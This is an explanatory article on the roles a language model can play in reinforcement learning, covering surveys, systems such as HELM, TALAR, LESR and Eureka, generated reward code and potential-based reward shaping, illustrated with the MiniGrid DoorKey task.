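# Comparing the roles a language model can play in reinforcement learning: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator

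## The reinforcement learning loop and the four places a language model can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It has produced programs that play board and video games well, and engineers use it to control robots and energy systems. However, it usually needs a great many trials, and a standard learner starts each task with no knowledge of what keys, doors or walls are for. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it gains a good deal of general knowledge from this training. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Researchers have found several places in the learning process where such a model's knowledge can help, and the choice of place affects both how much computation the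 help requires and what happens when the model is wrong.

### One turn of the loop

The learner is the *agent*, and the system it acts on is the *environment*. Each turn begins when the agent receives an observation. The agent then chooses an action using its *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. The environment changes and sends back a new observation and a number called the *reward*. These turns repeat until the agent finishes the task or runs out of time, which completes an *episode*. A learning algorithm uses the record of these turns to adjust the policy.

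The usual formal model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In many tasks the agent observes only part of the state, so its policy needs some memory of earlier observations.

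The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ below 1, early rewards count for more than late ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the immediate reward.

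Since a reward can lie many steps ahead, most algorithms also estimate a *value function*, V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its present policy. One common way to learn it is to correct the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s′ is the state that followed and η is a small step size. Under this rule, the value of a goal spreads backwards one state at a time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the one that gathered the data.

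### A small task that is hard to learn

DoorKey-8×8 is a puzzle on an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. It is part of MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. The Farama Foundation's official documentation page, *Door Key*, lists seven actions, of which the task uses five: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle (which works the door). The agent observes a 7×7 window of tiles, each coded as three integers for the object, its colour and its state. A door's state is 0 when open, 1 when closed and 2 when locked. The agent also receives the direction it faces and a sentence stating the mission. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains that MiniGrid tasks of this kind generate a new room for every episode, so memorising a route does not help the agent.

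An agent that reaches the green square earns

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

and an agent that runs out of time earns 0. Success after a tenth of the allowed steps therefore pays 0.91, and success on the last step pays 0.1. Slowness costs the agent twice, once in this formula and again through discounting.

This is a *sparse reward*, meaning that the reward is 0 at nearly every step. An agent that fetched the key, opened the door and ran out of time one square short of the goal gets the same 0 as an agent that spent the episode walking into a wall. If every episode in a batch ends that way, PPO has no better-than-expected actions to reinforce, and the value function has no reward to spread back to earlier steps. The Farama Foundation says the sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms. The result is poor *sample efficiency*, meaning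 that the agent needs many steps in the environment to reach a given level of performance. Those steps take little compute in a gridworld, but on a physical robot they take hours and wear out parts.

A common remedy is *reward shaping*, the addition of intermediate rewards. It is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer pays 0.1 every time the door opens. The agent can then stand in the doorway and toggle the door open and shut, and after ten openings it has collected 1.0, more than the goal can ever pay. That is *reward hacking*: high reward without the behaviour the designer wanted. Murphy gives a similar case of a football-playing agent that touches the ball over and over, and restates a 1999 result on how to avoid the problem. If the extra reward has the form

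$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for some function Φ that scores states, the best policy stays the same. Let Φ be 0.5 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, with γ = 0.99. Opening the door then pays 0.495 and shutting it costs 0.5, so the toggling agent loses a little on every cycle. Someone still has to choose Φ, and that takes knowledge of the task.

### Four roles for the model

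*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) groups the ways of bringing in outside knowledge by where a pretrained model's output enters the loop. It names four roles and divides each in two.

An **information processor** changes what the policy receives as input. It can work as a *feature extractor*, which turns a raw observation into a vector of numbers that a smaller network learns from. Some designers freeze the extractor, while others fine-tune it so that, for example, a change of lighting barely alters the vector. It can also work as a *translator*, which turns free-form language (an instruction or a description of the surroundings) into a compact formal language made for the task. In DoorKey, the model might reduce the tile codes and the mission sentence to "key two squares ahead, door locked, hands empty".

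As a **reward designer**, the model defines the reward and leaves the observations unchanged. With an *implicit* reward, the model supplies the number itself, either by answering a prompt or by measuring how well an image of the scene matches a written goal. With an *explicit* reward, it writes code that computes the number. People can read this code, and it runs without the model. For DoorKey, the model could write a function that gives one reward for picking up the key and another for unlocking the door, each only once.

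The **decision-maker** role covers both *action-making*, where the model outputs the action, and *action-guiding*, where the model advises a separate agent that chooses the action. Cao and colleagues describe action-making mostly for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without a live environment. The model reads a sequence of states, actions and desired returns and predicts the next action. An action-guiding model either narrows a long list of possible actions to a few sensible ones or proposes expert actions, which the training objective then pushes the agent towards. In DoorKey, the model might advise "toggle" when the agent faces the locked door and is holding the key.

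The **generator** role covers two jobs that have little in common. A *world simulator* predicts the next state, and often the reward, so that the agent can practise on imagined episodes. A *policy interpreter* takes a record of states and actions and explains the behaviour in words. In DoorKey, the simulator would predict that the locked door will open if the agent toggles it while holding the key, and the interpreter would explain why the trained agent turned away from the green square. The explanation has no effect on learning unless somebody acts on it, for instance by rewriting the reward.

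The scheme is still in use. Murphy follows the same four categories, though with only world models under the fourth, and *MIRA* (2026), which trains an agent with limited guidance from a language model, uses them to organise earlier work. The categories are looser than their names suggest. Cao and colleagues define their subject as the use of pretrained models that already hold knowledge, but some of their world simulators do not fit that definition well. IRIS, for example, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play. Its success is evidence that transformers can model dynamics, but it has little bearing on whether knowledge from text helps.

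Cao and colleagues also compare the roles. Their assessment comes to this:

| Role | Main strengths | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information processor | Handles complex inputs of several kinds; turns natural language into a form the agent can use | Computational cost; specialised subjects that pretraining did not cover |
| Reward designer | Makes rewards easier to specify, especially where they are sparse or complex; brings the objective closer to what people intend | Rewards may miss the details of a task or its long-term goals, above all in specialised domains |
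| Decision-maker | Better sample efficiency and exploration; suits tasks that need complex reasoning or long plans | Too slow for some real-time decisions; passes on biases from the training data |
| Generator | Better sample efficiency through simulation; makes policies easier to understand | Simulated dynamics may depart from the real ones; explanations may be inaccurate or beside the point |

The survey compares the roles qualitatively. It does not measure the resources each role requires or how often it errs, and it does not test two roles on the same task. It quotes figures from individual papers. In one, a decision-maker that started from a pretrained language model improved completion of unfamiliar tasks by 43.6% over a similar network without that start. In another, advice from a language model cut the number of training iterations by a factor of between 1 (no saving) and 9. In a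 third, a system that used a language model to set a robot's reward parameters handled 90% of the designed tasks, against 50% for the baseline. These figures cannot be used to rank the roles because each comes from a different task and baseline.

Some of the limits also seem to depend more on how the model is used than on its role. The table lists computational demands as a limit of the information processor and the decision-maker, but a reward designer that scores every step calls the model as often as a decision-maker that picks every action, while one that writes code once may hardly call it at all. Gaps in specialised knowledge, which the table lists for two roles, could equally affect a simulator.

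### A rival scheme with three roles

*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp et al., 2025) divides much of the same literature into three roles. The model can be the *agent*, which chooses the actions, with or without fine-tuning. It can be the *planner*, which breaks a task into sub-goals, either all at the start or one at a time. Or it can supply the *reward*, as code or as a model that gives a score.

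The two schemes agree almost exactly on rewards, since a reward function in code is what Cao and colleagues call an explicit reward, and a reward model is what they call an implicit one. They differ on decisions. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model proposes the next step and a learned value function checks whether the robot can carry it out. Cao and colleagues classify the model as a decision-maker, while Schoepp and colleagues classify it as a planner. They differ in the same way on LLM4Teach, in which a language model's suggestions steer an agent early in training and then fade. The planner category is useful to someone building a system, because a model that sets sub-goals can run far less often than one that picks each move. In DoorKey, the language model could name three sub-goals at the start (key, door, green square) and leave every turn and step to the small network.

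The three-role scheme has no category for the information processor or the generator. Schoepp and colleagues acknowledge that some work falls outside their categories, including KALM, which uses a language model to produce imaginary episodes for the agent to learn from. KALM counts as a world simulator in Cao's four-role scheme. For a reader choosing among all the uses, Cao's scheme leaves out less, and it covers planners as action-guiding decision-makers.

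A third survey, *Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025), reviews about 40 papers and sorts them by a different criterion, whether the language model's weights change. Training-free methods rely on prompts, examples and retrieved text, while fine-tuning methods adapt the model to the environment. A designer faces this choice in any of the four roles, so the criterion works better as an addition to the roles than as a replacement for them.

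### Helping the learner and being the learner

All of these schemes concern language models that help reinforcement learning. A much larger body of work uses reinforcement learning to improve language models. Murphy treats the two separately, and Schoepp and colleagues leave out work that aims only to improve language models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) surveys this larger body of work across the stages of a model's training and use.

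When a language model is the learner, the loop is the same but the states, actions and rewards are different. In the simplest case, the state is the prompt plus the text produced so far, an action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. The directions can be told apart by which network the algorithm updates. In the DoorKey examples above, it updates a small policy network, and the language model supplies knowledge to that network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, it updates the language model itself, which is the only agent.

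The distinction between the agent and the language model that helps it has become less clear, because language models are now also used as agents that take many steps, using tools and reading the results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of how well such agents carry their training over to new domains, sets up the problem much as one would for DoorKey, with a policy, a sequence of states and a cumulative reward to maximise. It also notes that many practical environments report only success or failure at the end of the episode, so the reward is again sparse. These agents need help with the same difficulties as any others, and since 2025 that help has often come from another language model.

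Cao's roles also apply to such loops, because each role is defined by how an output is used, whatever kind of network is learning. In the Simia-RL framework, from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), one language model makes up the tool outputs and error messages that an agent would encounter and then assigns the reward, while reinforcement learning trains the agent, which is also a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses reinforcement learning first to help train the world model and then to train an agent inside that model's simulations, as an alternative to practice on a live search engine or terminal. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) and *EnvACE* (2026), a single model both chooses actions and predicts their consequences.

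## Using the model as information processor

An agent that starts from raw observations has to use the same reward to learn both what its inputs mean and how to act on them. When the reward is sparse, as in DoorKey, it learns both slowly. A language model used as an information processor supplies part of the interpretation in advance, as a vector of numbers, a statement in a formal language or code that computes features. Systems of each kind have produced gains, but these depend heavily on the task, and a plain learned network sometimes performs equally well.

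### Vectors from a frozen language model

The usual memory for an agent that sees only part of the state is an LSTM, a recurrent network that has to learn from scratch what to store. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a pretrained language model whose weights never change. Their system, HELM, goes through five operations at each step:

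1. It flattens the current image into a list of numbers *o* and multiplies the list by a fixed random matrix *P*. The product has the same length as a token embedding, the vector that stands for a token inside the language model.
2. It compares the product with every token embedding and takes a weighted average of the embeddings, with the most weight on the closest:
$$x = E^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,E\,P\,o)$$
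The rows of *E* are the token embeddings, and β sets how strongly the average favours the closest one.
3. It passes *x* to the language model, a TransformerXL with 257 million parameters. The model combines *x* with its stored activations from up to 511 earlier steps and returns a vector *h* that summarises the episode so far.
4. A small convolutional network encodes the current image, and HELM joins the result to *h*.
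5. A policy network with one hidden layer picks an action from the joined vector.

PPO trains only the convolutional network and the small policy and value networks. The random matrix needs no training because random projections roughly preserve distances, so clearly different images remain different after the projection.

In KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to fetch a key, go back to unlock a door and pick up the object behind it. Across 30 training runs, HELM scored significantly higher after 500,000 steps than an agent with an LSTM trained from scratch. It also beat the LSTM agent on four of six games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels.

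HELM does less well against an agent with no memory. On DoorKey-6×6, a smaller version of the running example, it only matched a memoryless convolutional network. Paischer and colleagues found that agents can solve five of their six MiniGrid tasks without memory. In the Procgen game dodgeball, the memoryless network beat HELM because no agent reached the stage where memory matters.

HELM also makes little use of what the language model knows about keys and doors. The random matrix ties images to arbitrary tokens, so that a closed door, for example, comes out closest to "recollection". Pretraining still matters, since the same network with random weights did worse and varied more between runs. A general ability to compress sequences seems to carry over from pretraining. Part of the gain over the memoryless network may have a simpler cause, because that network also improved when it received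 random noise in place of the language model's output, though it did not reach HELM's level.

### A memory in words

*Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) replaces HELM's random matrix with CLIP, a vision-language model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Before training, the system computes a CLIP vector for every token that CLIP and the language model share. In some environments, it first puts each token in a phrase such as "a screenshot of a". At each step, it computes the CLIP vector of the current image, finds the few tokens with the most similar vectors and passes them to the language model as text. The rest works as in HELM, but a person can now read what has entered the memory.

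Semantic HELM's largest gain came on a recognition task from Psychlab, a set of tests modelled on psychology experiments. The agent watches a stream of objects and swipes left or right to show whether it has seen each one before. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps and can require the agent to remember 50 objects. After 10 million steps, Semantic HELM clearly outperformed all the methods it was compared with. Two versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, did no better than a policy that always swipes the same way. Earlier methods had needed billions of steps to converge. On Avalon, a 3D survival game, Semantic HELM reached a human-normalised score of 0.155, against 0.146 for PPO without memory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

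In a MiniGrid memory task, the agent must recall whether it saw a key or a ball at the start of a corridor. CLIP labelled the key "narrow" and the ball "miner", yet the agent matched the final performance of the newer Dreamer and learned faster. Paischer and colleagues also tried a mapping to tokens that does not preserve meaning. Performance fell sharply, which they took as evidence that semantics matter. The "narrow" and "miner" labels suggest a weaker conclusion for this task, that labels must be consistent and different from each other but do not have to be right.

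### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

In HELM, fine-tuning the language model for the task hurt performance on KeyCorridor. Paischer and colleagues tried tuning the whole model, only parts of it, and only the layer that feeds it, and all three did worse than the frozen model. They attribute this to the large network overfitting the small amount of data that the current policy collects, and to that data changing whenever the policy does. Every variant was trained for 500,000 steps, so a longer run might favour tuning.

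Contrastive fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because its training signal does not come from the reward. It takes an image and an altered copy of the same scene (different lighting, say) and pulls their vectors together, while it pushes the vectors of other scenes away. A common loss is InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

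*q* is the image's vector, *k*₊ is the vector of its altered copy, the *kᵢ* are the vectors of other scenes, and *W* is a weight matrix. Cao and colleagues omit the formula's minus sign, which is needed because the loss is minimised. They report that one system, which tuned a vision-language model this way, raised success on unfamiliar scenes by 18–20%, but they do not name the baseline. Another system, ReCoRe, adds a side task such as depth prediction so that the encoder keeps the scene's layout while it learns to ignore its appearance.

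The designer has to choose the alterations with the task in mind. An encoder trained to ignore colour would do no harm in DoorKey, which has one key and one door. In a room with a red key, a blue key and a red door, it would remove the information the agent needs to choose the right key.

Some recent systems encode text with a frozen language model and train a separate network to encode observations. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents in Craftax, a survival game on a grid. Qwen3-Embedding-4B encodes each goal description once, before training, and the observation encoder is trained from scratch. *DAIL* (2025) takes the same approach in BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks built on MiniGrid. It encodes instructions with CLIP's frozen text model plus one trainable layer, and it learns its own encoder for the 7×7×3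 grid of tile codes.

An experiment with Semantic HELM supports this division. Paischer and colleagues replaced the learned convolutional network with a frozen CLIP encoder, which left the agent without its own visual features for the current image, and performance on the memory task dropped. The frozen model worked as a memory but could not replace features learned for the task.

A smaller encoder can do better than a larger one. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares three fine-tuned text encoders on a gridworld described in words. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, gave more accurate estimates of how much an agent's actions influence its future than the encoders with 33 million and 110 million. This is only indirect evidence about the effect on return.

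### Translating instructions into a task language

People can phrase the same request in many ways, and an agent that receives the raw sentences may treat each phrasing as a separate task. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translotion* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls giving the agent raw sentences the outside-in approach. Its inside-out scheme first develops a compact language for the task and then translates every instruction into it.

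The method, TALAR, starts from 100,000 pairs of states from before and after a change, each with a sentence describing the change. A first network turns each pair into a string of zeros and ones. Some positions identify objects and others indicate whether a relation holds between them, so 1 100 010 could mean "the relation holds between object one and object two". Nobody defines the relations in advance. To make the code informative, training hides two tokens of the sentence, and BERT, an early language model, helps recover them from the remaining words and the code. The code improves the prediction only if it captures what changed. A second network, the translator, learns to produce the code from the sentence alone. Finally, PPO trains a policy that receives the state and the translated code, while the translator stays fixed.

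The test environment contains five balls and 80 possible instructions, such as moving the red ball to the left of the blue one. The agents trained on nine phrasings of each instruction. Pang and colleagues then tested them on nine new phrasings, and on the old ones with small errors such as a missing word. Success rates were as follows:

| Input to the policy | Known phrasings | New phrasings | Phrasings with errors |
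|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR's task language | 99.9% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| A separate code for every sentence | 86.5% | 47.6% | 62.1% |
| BERT encoding, reduced to zeros and ones | 64.0% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| BERT encoding, continuous | 60.7% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

TALAR beat the best baseline by 13.4 percentage points on known phrasings and 14.1 on new ones. Some of this lead probably comes from extra supervision. The BERT baselines had to learn to interpret sentences while they learned the task, whereas TALAR had 100,000 described examples. To collect them, Pang and colleagues first had to train a policy that could move any ball to any place. The form of the code mattered less than the translation. With a plain binary code in place of objects and relations, success on new phrasings was still 77.1%. A continuous code reached 78.1% but fell to 66.3% on sentences with errors, which suggests using discrete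 codes where users make typing mistakes.

TALAR's code is only partly readable. One of its relations tracked the blue ball and another the purple ball, but a third had no clear meaning. A designer who wants to check the translation can define the target language by hand. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2022) defines a formal language that can state facts about every element of an MDP. A parser turns an RLang program into a partial world model and a partial policy, which many kinds of learning algorithm can use. In DoorKey, the sentence "the key opens the locked door" would become a rule that if the agent toggles the door while holding the key, the door is open in the next state.

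Cao and colleagues describe how a language model can translate ordinary text into RLang rules, so that the agent does not have to discover them by trial and error. These rules are readable but limited to a fixed vocabulary, so they cannot express a fact for which the designer provided no term. A parser can reject a malformed rule, but it cannot detect that a well-formed rule is false.

### Code that computes features

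In the third approach, the language model writes a program that computes useful quantities from the raw state, and the agent trains with the program alone. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called LESR. It runs in four stages:

1. A prompt describes the task and the meaning of each number in the state. GPT-4 replies with a Python function that computes extra features and a second function that computes a small bonus reward from them. The system collects six such pairs.
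2. Each pair trains its own agent for 800,000 steps. The agent receives the raw state with the new features appended.
3. GPT-4 receives each agent's score, together with a measure of how smoothly the reward varies with each feature. It suggests improvements and writes six new pairs.
4. After three rounds, the best pair trains a final agent for a million steps.

The smoothness measure is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest change in reward *r* per unit of change in a feature *x*:

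$$\mathrm{Lip} = \sup \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{|x_1 - x_2|}$$

A low value means that states with similar features earn similar rewards, which makes the value function easier to fit. In a maze where the state lists only the coordinates of the agent and the target, for example, adding the distance between them gave a smoother value function and faster learning. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the environment and the policy are deterministic,

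$$\mathrm{Lip}(V) \le K_1\,\frac{1-(\gamma K_2)^H}{1-\gamma K_2}$$

where *K*₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, *K*₂ that of the environment's dynamics and *H* the episode length. Halving *K*₁ therefore halves the bound. The measure has a weakness, however, in that it depends on units. If the code multiplies a feature by ten, the constant falls to a tenth and the agent has learned nothing new.

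The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. On five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, LESR's return was on average 29% higher than TD3's, and 24% higher with the features alone, without the bonus reward. The features alone added 52% on a four-legged robot and 55% on a swimmer, but only 3–5% on the other three tasks. They also raised success at pushing a block with a robot arm from 7% to 78%, but on two tasks with a robot hand the agent did slightly worse than TD3. In three mazes, the success rate was 0 with the features alone and at most 17% with the bonus reward added.

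These comparisons leave out the training steps used in the search. Three rounds of six agents at 800,000 steps each come to 14.4 million steps, while TD3 had one million. The search also seems to be necessary, since a single round of ten candidates without feedback gave an average gain of only 3% on the locomotion tasks. The extra steps are easier to justify when several agents can share the result. The functions found with TD3, together with the bonus, raised PPO's success at the pushing task from 6% to 81%. Because LESR searches over observations and rewards together, it fits two of Cao's roles, as does LIMEN, which searches the same way.

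For DoorKey, a feature function might turn the codes of the 49 visible squares into features as in this table.

| In the agent's view | Raw codes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own square, hands empty | (1, 0, 0) | holding key 0 |
| Yellow key, two squares ahead | (5, 4, 0) | key visible 1, ahead 2, right 0 |
| Locked yellow door, three ahead and one to the right | (4, 4, 2) | door visible 1, locked 1, ahead 3, right 1 |
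| No green square in view | no square with object code 8 | goal visible 0, ahead 0, right 0 |
| The other 46 squares | 138 more numbers | none |
| Computed from the features above | none | distance to the next object needed 2 |

The function reduces 147 numbers to twelve: (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2). The last number requires the most knowledge of the task, because the code must encode that the key comes before the door and the door before the goal. The vector omits the walls, which is a good reason to append it to the raw observation, as LESR does. It also describes only a single view, so when the agent turns away from the key, "key visible" drops to 0 and the key's position is lost unless the code or the policy has a memory.

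### Which form to use, and how often to call the model

The choice of representation largely depends on the type of input. Code suits states whose numbers have documented meanings, such as joint angles or tile codes. A person can read and correct code, but it cannot easily describe a photograph, so vectors from a vision-language model suit photographs better. Vectors keep detail that nobody thought to name, but they are hard to inspect. Short text, as in Semantic HELM, is easier to check than vectors but discards more detail.

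How often the system needs to call the language model depends on how often the input changes. An instruction usually stays the same for a whole episode, so the system can translate it once and store the result. A fixed list of goals needs encoding only once for all of training. HELM and Semantic HELM run their language model at every step, which slows the collection of experience. Before accepting this slowdown, a designer should train a memoryless network on the same task. In HELM's MiniGrid tests, that baseline would have shown that five of the six tasks did not need memory.

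A frozen model is the safer starting point when the agent can collect little data. Tuning the model makes more sense when the deployed agent will encounter changes in appearance that the designer can list and imitate. Contrastive training then provides a signal that does not depend on a sparse reward.

### How the role fails and how to notice

A policy can use only the information in its input. If the DoorKey function left out "holding key" and the agent received only that function's output, its input at the locked door would be the same with and without the key. A policy without memory would then have to act the same way in both cases, however long it trained. The usual symptom is a learning curve that levels off below that of an agent with raw observations. HELM can lose information this way because its random projection can give similar-looking images nearly the same vector. Semantic HELM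 sometimes gave different Psychlab objects the same token, mostly because the image resolution was too low, and raising it fixed the problem. A designer can check for this fault by searching recorded states for pairs that have the same features but need different actions. Theory also bounds how much return an agent can lose by using a lossy description. The simplest protection is to keep the raw state alongside the generated features. When Wang and colleagues removed the raw state, performance fell.

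Other features are accurate but irrelevant to the task. CLIP tended to label scenes from Avalon "screenshot" or "biome", which does not help an agent escape a predator. Paischer and colleagues reduced the problem by putting those words into the prompt phrases, so that they no longer competed with the names of objects. One of LESR's functions for the swimmer computed gravitational energy, although the swimmer moves in a flat pool, and a "distance moved" that copied a number already in the state. Such features do little harm when the agent also receives the raw state, but they add inputs without adding information. The designer can find them by replacing each feature with a constant and retraining. If the score does not change, the feature was not needed.

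An agent given a mistranslated instruction competently carries out the wrong task. TALAR's results give a rough estimate of how often this happens. The policy and the 80 tasks were the same for known and new phrasings, so the fall from 99.9% to 78.3% must come from the translation. An average over familiar phrasings would hide this problem. Researchers can test for it by holding back some paraphrases of every instruction and checking that all of them produce the same translation and behaviour.

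The model may also describe things that are not there. Paischer and colleagues tried BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, on a MiniGrid image. It got the colours and shapes right but combined them wrongly, reporting a nonexistent green square and a nonexistent green arrow pointing left. In an Avalon scene it put a frog on top of a rock that was beside it. Semantic HELM's own labels included "sword" for a bee's feelers and "crab" for the same bee once it was dead. A label that is always wrong in the same way may be harmless, as "narrow" was for the key, but one that changes while the object stays the same gives the policy false evidence. The learning curve doesn't distinguish this problem from other causes of slow learning. Researchers can detect it by comparing the descriptions with the true state, which a simulator can provide at every step. In DoorKey, a few lines of code can compare "the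 door is open" with the door's state code. On a physical robot, a person has to label a sample of images by hand.

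## Using the model as reward designer by having it write code

An agent maximises whatever its reward function computes, so a poor reward gives it a different goal, whereas a poor feature usually slows its learning. Generated reward code is still attractive because people can read it and it runs without the language model. However, good code is hard to tell from bad, because two functions that look equally sensible can produce agents that behave very differently.

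### The loop

People have long designed rewards by trial and error, and systems that use a language model automate the same cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark named BIRD, divides the cycle into five stages:

1. **Generate.** The model receives a description of the task and usually the environment's source code, without any reward that came with it. It writes one or more candidate reward functions, normally in Python.
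2. **Check.** A program confirms that each candidate runs and returns a finite number. Some systems send error messages back to the model for repair.
3. **Train.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy under each candidate.
4. **Evaluate.** The system judges each trained policy by something other than the candidate reward, such as its success rate.
5. **Select and revise.** The system keeps the best candidate, or several, and the model uses the results to write the next batch.

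The agent learns from the reward at every step but never receives the score from the fourth stage. In DoorKey, the reward might give points for picking up the key and opening the door, while the score is the share of episodes that end on the green square.

In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button, and all eight passed the checks. After a million steps of training with each function, the best policy succeeded in 89% of episodes and the worst in none. Because of differences like this, the loop trains a policy for every candidate, despite the computation required.

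### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that many later ones extend. Eureka gives GPT-4 the task description and the environment's code, but no task-specific hints or templates. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and PPO trains a policy on each one that runs without errors, using a simulator that handles many copies of the environment at once. Eureka then puts the best function into the next prompt along with a *reward reflection*, a text summary of how the score and each part of the reward changed during training. If one term stayed flat, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or rewrite it. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions per task.

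The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, across 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka's rewards beat the expert ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one suite and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

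In the comparison between Eureka's rewards and those written by experts, the training settings favoured the experts, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned those settings to the expert rewards. Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its reward from many candidates using the same score that decided the final comparison.

Feedback helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts, since two rounds of 16 functions worked better than a single round of 32. When GPT-4 saw only the score and not the breakdown by component, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%. Starting Eureka from an expert's reward function gave better results than either the expert's function or Eureka alone on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

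In a further test, a person's written comments replaced the automatic reflection for a simulated humanoid learning to run. Twenty people compared videos of this runner with videos of the runner that had the best score. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower.

### Text2Reward and feedback from people

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) bases its revision stage entirely on users' comments. GPT-4 first receives an expert's short description of the environment as Python classes, a list of useful functions and, in some runs, a reward from a similar task as an example. The system runs the code GPT-4 writes and returns any error messages until the code works, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches a video of the policy and describes what is wrong with it, without having to read any code, and GPT-4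 revises the reward.

This kind of feedback can clarify an ambiguous instruction. Xie and colleagues told a four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. One sentence about the position of its torso corrected the result. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example, but helped less when it had not. Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves, so the experiment does not test how well ordinary users would do.

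Without any feedback, the generated reward code performed about as well as expert code, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. It did better on door opening, but the policy learned faster there partly because the generated reward left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

The bonus that made toggling the door unprofitable, *F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), is an example of *potential-based shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. The best policy survives such bonuses because, over an episode of *T* steps, they cancel in pairs once discounted, and only the two ends remain:

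$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every final state is 0, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same result for episodes of fixed length without discounting.

For a DoorKey example, let γ be 0.99 and the time limit 640 steps. Two agents pick up the key on their 10th action. The first opens the door on its 20th action and reaches the goal on its 30th. The second keeps the key and wanders until time runs out. One possible bonus pays 0.01 for every step that ends with the key in hand and the door still locked. The alternative is a potential of 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key, 0.6 with the door open and 0 at the end of the episode. The discounted returns are as follows:

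| Reward | Reaches the goal on step 30 | Keeps the key until step 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 0.716 | 0 |
| With 0.01 per step for holding the key | 0.803 | 0.912 |
| With the potential | 0.716 | 0 |

The agent gets more reward under the per-step bonus if it never opens the door. With potential-based shaping, it gets 0.297 as soon as it picks up the key and 0.294 when it opens the door, and it loses 0.003 for each idle step with the key. PPO can therefore reinforce these two actions long before the agent first reaches the goal. The last step subtracts 0.6, but the goal's own reward of 0.96 more than offsets this.

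Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known faults in shaped rewards to bonuses that do not have this form. In one case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

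*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for any potential Φ, however inaccurate, and even for one that changes during training, provided that terminal states have a potential of zero. The paper's method uses a vision-language model to build Φ and improve it during training. A bad potential can still slow learning, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

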